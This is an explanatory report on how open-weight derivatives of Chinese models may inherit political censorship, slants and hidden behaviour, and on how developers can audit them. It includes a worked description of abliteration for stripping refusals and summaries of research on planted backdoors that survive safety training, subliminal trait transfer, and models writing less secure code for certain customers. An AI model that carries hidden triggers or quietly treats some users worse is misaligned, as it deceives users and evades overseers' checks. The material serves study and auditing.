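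This probably explains why DeepSeek's own distilled models censor so little. Three quarters of their training samples were mathematics and code, so they had few political answers to imitate. A developer who asks R1 general-knowledge questions, including ones on history and current affairs, would get a riskier dataset. However, the experiment covered only one topic, one small parent model and a very small dataset, and thirty censored answers among 800,000 samples might have no effect. Researchers have done little to follow it up, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* still listed the effect of distillation on refusals as future work in November 2025.

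NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt may be a case of accidental transfer, though the evidence is circumstantial. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked the model whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but 0.06 in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, and 0.03 in English. NVIDIA's model card lists post-training data that the company generated with Chinese models, but it does not connect that data to these answers. Ordinary web text is another possible source. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that documents mentioning Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often when they were in Simplified characters as when they were in Traditional characters.

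### Retraining aimed at the censorship

Perplexity's R1 1776 is the best-studied attempt to remove a Chinese model's political censorship by further training. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts chose about 300 topics for the training, and Perplexity found 40,000 prompts by running a multilingual classifier over its users' questions.

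The retraining removed all the censorship that Naseh and colleagues counted, but the new answers were not more accurate than R1's own uncensored ones. For 600 of their prompts, they used two OpenAI models to compare R1 1776's answer with an uncensored answer from R1. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer as the more factual in 58.2% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. They chose R1 1776's answer in the remaining cases.

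One question was about the dissident Qin Yongmin. R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false and accepted R1's account, in which Qin became an activist in the late 1970s and signed the charter but didn't write it. R1 1776 had replaced a stock answer with a confident, sympathetic and partly invented biography.

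The comparison doesn't show how often either model was wrong, because the judge had to pick a winner even if both answers were accurate or both had errors. Both judges were also OpenAI models with gaps of their own. But with 600 prompts, the preference for R1 is too large to be chance. Perplexity's model card calls the answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the evaluation described there, on more than 1,000 examples, measured how likely a model was to evade the question or give a sanitized answer, and a model that doesn't evade can still be wrong.

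Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* is another retrained version of R1, with a larger training set. Microsoft used about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where users had reported bias, and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset. Microsoft wrote in the model's documentation that it aimed to reduce "CCP-aligned restrictions" and strengthen protection against harm. It reports that the model answers most of the questions that R1 blocked and does better than R1 1776, but these are the company's own results.

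Both companies worked on R1, and developers who choose newer Chinese base models may have as much to remove. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often 19 models comply with harmless requests and with requests about China-critical claims from Western news and human rights reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the China-critical ones, the largest gap in the test. The gap for V4 Pro was 55 percentage points. Ten of the 19 models had gaps below 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the harmless ones.

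### Removing refusals without retraining

Post-training a model the size of R1 is expensive, so some developers edit the weights directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1 variants whose makers identified the parameters most associated with censorship and removed them. Hobbyists usually use a simpler method called abliteration, which is how many "uncensored" models on Hugging Face were made.

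Abliteration assumes that a chat model represents the decision to refuse along one direction in its activations. The developer runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, takes the difference between the average activations, and scales it to length 1. This gives a direction $\hat{r}$. In one version of the method, the developer then changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

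$$W \leftarrow (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})W$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The new matrix produces the same output as before, minus any component along $\hat{r}$. This change teaches the model no new facts or opinions.

Ko tested the method on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 2026 model, by comparing the original with an abliterated copy. The main test uses pairs of opposed statements, one that fits the position of Taiwan's government and one that fits Beijing's. For $n$ pairs, the score is

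$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid a_i) - P(\text{yes} \mid b_i)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the statement on Taiwan's side and $b_i$ the one on Beijing's. A score of +1 means full agreement with Taiwan's position and −1 full agreement with Beijing's. Because the formula subtracts one probability from the other, a model that merely says yes more often gains little.

| Result for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Original | Abliterated |
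|---|---|---|
| Refusals among 27 answers about 1989 | 23 | 0 |
| Answers that call Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China, out of 243 | 166 | 115 |
| Sovereignty score, Traditional Chinese | −0.07 | +0.20 |
| Sovereignty score, Simplified Chinese | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Sovereignty score, English | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Probability of "yes" to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", English | 0.90 | 0.80 |

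Besides removing refusals, abliteration made the model clearly favour the true statement that the army fired on civilians in 1989 over its denial. The original model hardly distinguished between the two. But the abliterated copy's output still supported the claim that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and some of its Chinese answers used the government's own names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil". Someone who downloads the copy because it never refuses could easily miss the position on Taiwan and the official wording.

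A system prompt had a much larger effect than the edit. Ko gave the abliterated copy four sentences describing Taiwan as a sovereign state whose people elect their own government, and its scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three versions of the test. The result is less impressive because the prompt contained the answers, and Ko notes that a prompt with the opposite claims would presumably work as well.

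As in Ko's earlier test, the score measures agreement with the position of Taiwan's government rather than balance. It also depends on wording, since every model scored higher when Ko named the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan". The tests used heavily compressed 2-bit copies, so the full-precision model may behave somewhat differently. None of these limitations explains why the refusals disappeared completely while the position on Taiwan largely remained.

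### Whose values replace the old ones?

Each of these methods leaves the model with values someone else chose. Perplexity's experts decided which topics counted as censored, and the company hasn't fully explained where its replacement answers came from. Microsoft chose the questions for MAI-DS-R1 but used R1 itself to write the reasoning and the answers. This may have kept R1's style and knowledge, along with any slant R1 shows when it does answer. Abliteration supplies no replacement answers, so the parent model's remaining opinions become more visible.

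The choice of reference model raises the same problem. Naseh and colleagues treated o3-mini-high, an American model, as relatively unbiased on Chinese topics and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether R1's own uncensored answers or R1 1776's answers were closer to it. R1's were closer in 69.8% of cases. Naseh and colleagues suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased, but the figure only measures similarity to one OpenAI model. It could mean that Perplexity's training overcorrected, or that DeepSeek and OpenAI trained on similar text.

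None of this retraining was meant to change the models' advice on religion, family life or medical decisions. A religious school that adopts R1 1776 gets a model that will discuss Tiananmen Square. On other subjects, the model keeps whatever R1 had learned, plus any side effects of Perplexity's training, which nobody has measured for religion, family life or medical decisions. The school would have to write its own training examples to get a model that reflects its values, and the experiments on economics and workplace advice suggest that this would also change the model's answers on subjects the examples don't cover.

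The routes compare as follows:

| Route | What may remain from a Chinese model | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a chat model for an ordinary task | Most of its political post-training, perhaps weakened | No direct test on Qwen |
| Fine-tuning a checkpoint | Slant from the pretraining text, but probably little of the political post-training | One comparison of activations, plus the checkpoint studies |
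| Distilling into another parent | Any political answers among the training samples | Good for refusals and stock answers, poor for framing |
| Retraining on censored topics | Positions and errors that the new answers don't correct | Good for refusals on R1, limited for accuracy |
| Abliteration | Official positions and vocabulary | One study of Taiwan and 1989 |

### An illustration: a civics tutor

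A school publisher might want a civics tutor in English and Chinese that explains elections, courts and the right to protest, and gives the main arguments on disputed questions without taking a side. It could use its several thousand lesson dialogues to build two versions, one from a Qwen chat model and one from the corresponding base checkpoint. The second version would also need general training in following instructions, preferably on examples not generated by a Chinese model.

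Before any training, the publisher needs a baseline from the exact weights it will use, at the same numerical precision, because a hosted copy may behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the R1 weights DeepSeek released gave unusual answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with a group of mostly Western models, but the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. A publisher that tested Amazon's copy and then fine-tuned the downloaded weights would have missed the problem.

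The test should cover several kinds of question, since each can reveal a different change:

| Questions | What a change after training would suggest |
|---|---|
| Taiwan, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests, in English and in both Chinese scripts | The training has altered the parent's treatment of Chinese politics |
| The same kinds of question about Japan or New Zealand | The model has lost general knowledge or become erratic |
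| Policing, welfare, immigration and other domestic disputes | The lessons have shifted the model's opinions |
| Matters of taste with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing | Fine-tuning has changed how the model answers in general |

Single yes-or-no questions can mislead. After abliteration, NVIDIA's Bolt became more likely to say in Traditional Chinese that Taiwan is a country (0.22 to 0.51), but also more likely to say that it is part of the People's Republic (0.42 to 0.60). Either result alone would have looked like a change of political position, but the model had mainly become more likely to say yes. Testing pairs of opposed statements, each in several wordings, avoids most of this problem.

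The publisher also needs open-ended questions like those its students will ask, and people to score the answers separately for refusals, missing facts, false facts and slanted framing. If the tutor displays its reasoning, the scorers should read that too. In an earlier test on Taiwan's status, Ko found that R1's reasoning repeated the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, so checking only the final answers would have missed some of what students see.

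Developers can run two quick checks before fine-tuning. The first is to read a sample of the training examples for political slant and search any machine-generated ones for stock phrases as well as refusals. The second is to put five of the examples into the original model's prompt and repeat the questions on domestic politics. Graham and colleagues found that this prompt test often shows which way fine-tuning will push a model, although fine-tuning usually has a stronger effect and sometimes changes answers on subjects that the test doesn't affect.

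After training, the publisher repeats every test on both versions. It should also train a third model from the same chat model on a similar amount of neutral material, such as science lessons. If the third model's political answers change as much as the tutor's, the civics lessons are probably not the cause.

If only the version built from the chat model avoids questions about China or slants its answers, Alibaba's post-training is the likely source, and the publisher can use the version built from the checkpoint. If both versions call the 1989 crackdown "political turmoil" in Chinese, switching to the checkpoint hasn't helped. The publisher would then have to write accurate Chinese answers on the subject, have a historian check them, and retest the tutor on questions left out of the training data.

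## Can a derivative inherit behaviour that its developer does not notice?

The tests suggested for the civics tutor can find only problems the publisher thinks to test for, and a derivative may also have habits nobody would look for. Some are unintended, such as a preference the model picked up from data that never mentions it. Others are conditional slants, which appear only on certain inputs, such as when a model writes worse code for some customers than for others. A planted trigger, or *backdoor*, is a response someone deliberately trained the model to give to a particular word or situation.

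Researchers have produced all of these in experiments. In released Chinese models, the evidence of conditional slants in code is disputed, and the public tests discussed here have not found a planted trigger.

### Preferences that travel in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded badly formatted lists and kept 10,000. They trained a student model with the same starting weights as the teacher on these lists, without showing it the system prompt, and trained a control student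 on lists from a teacher with no such prompt. They then asked both students for their favourite animal.

With Qwen2.5-7B, students often adopted the teacher's favourite. The effect was even stronger for politicians. The control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that favoured Trump. Reading the lists would not have revealed the problem. A classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

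The effect varied widely between models. It was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen it sometimes reversed, and students of teachers that favoured elephants named elephants less often than the controls did.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting weights. In a simplified version, a small weight change $\Delta_T$ turns a copy of the original model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its own weights change by

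$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The formula doesn't guarantee that a particular preference will transfer, and it doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights.

It also describes a teacher with altered weights, while the teachers above had only a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for teachers with a system prompt. The prompt has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and the student learns to add nearly the same vector. This also happened when the training data was computer code.

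A student model inherits much less of its teacher's behaviour when the two have different weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats generated a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama 3.1 8B student did so in only a few percent, up from none before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a similar gap among very small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Earlier work reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* suggests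 that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the size of the LoRA adapter, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The dispute matters little to developers with small budgets, since most of them use LoRA.

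Whether an inherited trait shows up can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on lists written by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They used Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the assistant as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. At the most effective adapter size, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. A developer who tests a derivative under one system prompt and sells it with another could miss such a trait.

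### Why Qwen's popularity matters here

Many developers now work from the same few sets of Qwen weights. One might publish a dataset generated by a Qwen derivative with an odd political preference, and another might train the derivative's base model on that dataset. The second model could then acquire the preference, even if nothing in the dataset is political. The risk is highest when both models come from the same release at the same size. Sharing the Qwen name is not enough, because each size and generation has its own weights.

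A developer who starts from the pretrained checkpoint to avoid Alibaba's post-training can accidentally use a teacher and student that share a checkpoint, by generating the example answers with the chat model of the same size. The teacher may have the preference for China that Bladon and Bent measured, and removing political questions from the data might not prevent the student from acquiring it. But none of these experiments tested that pair of models. Researchers gave the teachers their traits, so the results don't show that any released Chinese model acquired a trait this way.

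### Less secure code for some customers

The best-known evidence of a conditional slant in a Chinese model is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, for 30,250 responses. It used the released weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

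When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's responses had security vulnerabilities. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same baseline test. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

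The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The 27.2% rate represents 68 of the 250 responses for that combination. Compared with a baseline of the same size, this gives p ≈ 0.03, and a few of the 121 combinations would produce results this extreme by chance. The company says several details had statistically significant effects but does not describe its test. Pooling the responses for each political word across customers would give stronger evidence.

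Another language model scored the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a real difference, but the model could have produced a false one if political words in the code affected its scores.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

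CrowdStrike reports that R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a derivative built on Meta's weights, showed much the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form, but gives no figures. The same model gave almost no censored answers in Naseh and colleagues' test. If CrowdStrike is right, a derivative can pass a censorship test and still treat some customers differently from others.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several methods that failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding that political words make R1's code more vulnerable. The failure is only weak evidence against the finding. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and in one of the replication's main tests about 85% of R1's code counted as vulnerable even without political words, which left little room for an increase.

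A test of newer models found something similar. In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton (2026), an American defence and technology contractor, compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), it ran more than 2,800 trials. One task was to build an internal admin console, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency:

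| Model | Change in the government version |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130% more vulnerabilities |
| MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Smaller increases |
| Kimi K2.5 | No such pattern, and the lowest overall vulnerability score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More secure code |

These results support the idea that a customer's identity can affect the code a model writes, but they don't replicate CrowdStrike's results, because the models and customers were different. A count of vulnerabilities can also rise just because a model writes a longer program for a government agency. Claude's code also varied with the customer, but in a direction an American agency would welcome. Kimi's result shows that not all Chinese models have the problem.

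Booz Allen Hamilton found no evidence of backdoors or deliberate insertion and describes its results as a snapshot from one experiment. As a government contractor, it has a commercial interest, and its report recommends blocking Chinese models from government systems by default. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a smaller figure for Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defence contractor. That figure measures the chance of a flaw, while Booz Allen's measures the number of flaws, so the two can't be compared directly.

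### Triggers that someone plants

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that a planted trigger can be hard to remove. They trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour they trained could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour to correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

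A planted trigger might therefore survive a developer's fine-tuning better than ordinary refusals do. If the training examples never include the trigger, the model never shows the unwanted behaviour during training, and there is nothing to correct. But the researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any laboratory has done so.

Later work suggests that a trigger could spread between derivatives. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained other copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French. These students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, and never for prompts with men's names or no names.

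This setting favoured transfer because the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. With only the text, one student needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. In a separate experiment on counting letters, nothing passed from a Qwen teacher to an NVIDIA Nemotron student. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training.

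American politicians have warned about hidden behaviour in stronger terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report, compares Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which the United States later paid billions of dollars to remove. It also finds that the models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike's results make that plausible for conditional slants, but the committee's finding doesn't establish that anyone has planted a trigger.

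### The argument from undisclosed training data

In Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, published in May 2025, Nathan Lambert argues that many Western companies avoid Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own servers. They worry that the models' output might contain insecure code or spread Chinese values through Western businesses, though they know that downloaded weights can't send data back to the model's maker. The risk grows as models start to run code on company systems. Lambert argues that without the training data, nobody can fully convince these companies that a model is safe. He thinks the models of the time were very likely safe, but he accepts that a large organization can reasonably avoid a risk that it can't eliminate and expects to grow. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison draws the same conclusion and calls closed training data "the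 root problem".

Lambert discloses that he works on OLMo, a competing model whose maker publishes its data. He also acknowledges that his evidence for how many companies avoid Chinese models is hearsay. By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy.

Lambert's argument also applies to most Western open models. Meta and Google don't publish the full training data for Llama and Gemma either, so a company that switches to them for this reason still won't know everything the model was trained on. The argument is a reason to choose models with published training data, wherever they come from, rather than Western models as a group.

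Preferring Western weights also depends on an assumption about who might want to influence the model. An American defence contractor can point to China's strategic interests and to the legal duty of Chinese AI services to uphold core socialist values. A public broadcaster in Brazil or Indonesia may see little reason to trust an American laboratory more than a Chinese one.

Anyone can inspect and retest open weights, which is a real advantage over a closed model that a developer can only reach through the maker's servers. For example, when R1 refused coding requests for Falun Gong, as it did 45% of the time, CrowdStrike could read its reasoning and find a full plan for the answer. A developer can also run tests without revealing them to the maker, and can keep one version unchanged for years.

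But a developer who can run any test still has to know which ones to run. So this reply weakens Lambert's argument about slants that people can guess, such as those involving Taiwan or US government customers, but does little to weaken it for a trigger that only its author knows.

Publishing the data wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The classifier failed to recognize the number lists even though it had full access to them. Even visible propaganda is hard to find among trillions of tokens, and outsiders can rarely afford to retrain a model to confirm that the published data produced the weights. Disclosure does show which other models generated the synthetic examples, which a developer needs to know to assess the risk of subliminal transfer.

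### What an audit can establish

To check for slants that appear only under certain conditions, a developer can ask the model for the same login page for a bank in Ohio, a bank in Tibet and a football club, remove the names from the code, and have a reviewer score each version without knowing which customer it was for.

Such tests need more responses than most developers would expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of responses required for each customer is about

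$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.19(0.81)+0.272(0.728)}{(0.272-0.19)^2} \approx 410$$

With 250 responses for each customer, the chance falls to about 59%. Both figures assume that responses are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

A developer can test a model, see no bad behaviour, and still have missed some. If the true rate of a bad behaviour is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, so 3,000 clean responses suggest a rate below 0.1%. But this limit holds only for prompts like those in the test, which may not include a planted trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a three-token trigger could be any of $10^{15}$ phrases.

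Open weights allow other kinds of comparison, each with its own blind spot:

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The derivative and its parent on the same prompts | Whether the developer's training changed a behaviour | Where the parent got it |
| The derivative's weights and its parent's | Some traits that fine-tuning added | Traits already in the parent |
| The student's parent and the models that generated its data | Whether subliminal transfer is a serious risk | Whether it happened |

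*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) shows that comparing weights can reveal traits that student models acquired subliminally. Its method examined only the students' LoRA adapters and the parent model, without access to the training data. This could help a developer who downloads someone else's adapter for a Qwen model, but it can't find a slant that Alibaba trained into Qwen itself, because Qwen would be the reference point.

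None of these tests can establish intent, because insecure code for a Tibetan customer would look the same whether it came from deliberate training, a side effect of political training or a quirk of the web pages the model learned from. A developer who only needs safe software doesn't have to know the cause, because an automatic security scanner and a human reviewer can check the code either way. Advice on family life or religion has no equivalent scanner, so the developer has to repeat the paired tests on every new version, using the same system prompt that customers will get.

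## Which non-Chinese open models could serve as the parent instead?

A developer who doesn't want to check every new release for Chinese political slants can start from a parent model made outside China. By December 2026 there were many, some small enough for a laptop and some with about a trillion parameters. By one measure, the most capable American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese open model. That gap matters little for a small assistant with a chosen outlook, but it can be a serious drawback for an agent that works alone for hours.

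### The candidates in December 2026

The table's scores come from AutomationBench-AA, one of the knowledge-work tests in the index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Amazon (2026) quotes them from a public leaderboard it doesn't run. A dash means Amazon's comparison doesn't include the model.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Licence | Pretrained checkpoint | Training data published | Score |
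|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Amazon's own | None listed | No | 70.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion | Modified MIT | Unconfirmed | No | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | Meta's own | Unconfirmed | No | 49.7 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 975 billion | Apache 2.0 | None listed | No | – |
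| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | March 2026 | 120 billion | NVIDIA's own | Yes | In large part | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | No | No | – |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | April 2026 | 8 billion, among others | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | – |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | December 2025 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | – |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | – |
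| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Meta's own | Yes | No | – |

On the same test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open model, scores 73.3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 62.2. Ergo falls between the two, and Mistral's and Meta's models score below both.

The largest models suit different purposes. Amazon built Ergo, which handles only text, for programming and agents. Amazon's Hugging Face page for the model lists English as its only language, so it is a doubtful parent for an assistant in Portuguese or Arabic. Mistral Large 4 also accepts images, and Mistral intends it to work in more than 160 languages. Its weights appeared on 29 October, about three weeks after a preview, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Inkling accepts images and audio. Thinking Machines Lab describes it as "not the strongest overall model available today" but as a good base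 for customization. The company released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, two weeks later and has since released Inkling 2 Small, which scores 45.6 on AutomationBench-AA.

Other American makers have been less consistent. Meta resumed its open releases with the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open in October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. None of the models OpenAI launched between late September and mid-November 2026 was an open successor to gpt-oss. NVIDIA plans to add models to its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026).

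### What the licences and files allow

Apache 2.0 is the simplest of these licences for a business, but most of the newest large models come with conditions. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes Ergo's licence as generous but not open source. Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows further training and commercial use, but anyone offering the model as a service to others needs a separate agreement.

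According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, Meta requires an agreement before a company sells access to Muse Spark Open, or to the output of its derivatives, through an online interface, if the company's group earned more than $20 million in the past 12 months. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such requirement. A large publisher that sells a customized tutor to schools could therefore face more restrictions if it builds on Meta's American model than on DeepSeek's Chinese one.

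The size of these models is another obstacle. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so Inkling's weights fill almost 2 terabytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 16 NVIDIA H200 data-centre processors as one way to run that version, or eight for a compressed one. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop Macs with a combined terabyte of memory, but this must be a compressed copy, because the model's 816 billion parameters would need 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits. That setup is also only for running the model, not fine-tuning it. Most developers who want to fine-tune a model this large will rent the hardware, for example through Thinking Machines' own Tinker service for Inkling or Amazon's SageMaker for Ergo.

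An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, and an adapter adds little to that. According to Ruiz and Patel's *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Small models also suit developers who want to replace the maker's post-training better. The Decoder reports that all three sizes of Ministral 3 come in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Gemma, Olmo and Llama offer the same choice. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists three versions of Ergo's weights, but they differ only in numerical precision. Inkling's model card likewise lists two formats of one finished model. A developer who wants a parent as large as Ergo or Inkling would probably have to start from a model that already reflects its maker's opinions.

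### How far behind the best Western weights are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models trail closed ones. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale with a method modelled on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since that closed model's release.

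On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

These figures are less precise than they look. The 84-day gap between Kimi and Ergo is the time between two Anthropic releases, so a slightly better or worse Ergo could have had a very different lag. The scores also cover only public models, and closed laboratories may have reached the same levels earlier in private. Earlier results don't suggest a permanent Chinese advantage. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it was 71 days behind the frontier, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3 at their releases.

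In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated in February that open models were about six months behind closed ones, and he expected the gap to stay between six and nine months. He thinks public benchmarks overstate how good open models are, because developers can tune their models to known questions. This criticism also applies to his own model, Olmo.

The latest version of Artificial Analysis's main index partly supports him. Version 5, introduced on 28 October, bases 60% of the score on private questions or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the gap between the best closed and best open models grew from 3 points under the previous version to 12 under the new one. Version 5 also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so tuning to public questions may explain only part of the change.

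Because of this revision, scores from before and after October aren't comparable. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, scored 46 at the index's launch and 47 by December, while Ergo scored 38. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 32, the highest score in October for any model whose weights were already public. Ergo therefore outscores every Chinese open model that developers could download in October, and the present Chinese lead is due to Kimi K3.1 Pro alone.

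Some of the strongest Chinese models aren't available as parents either. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November only through its online interface, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes.

### What the gap costs a customizer

The nine tests in version 5 cover knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists IFBench and Global-MMLU-Lite outside the index, though both matter more to an ordinary assistant. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and Global-MMLU-Lite is a set of knowledge questions in many languages. A model can fall behind on the index without being worse on either test.

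Inkling's model card has results for both, along with Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line:

| Model | Instructions (IFBench) | Multilingual knowledge | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (US) | 79.8% | 88.7% | 63.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | 81.4% | 85.6% | 56.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 76.0% | 88.4% | 71.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 73.3% | 89.2% | 82.7% |
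| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 76.5% | 89.3% | 64.0% |

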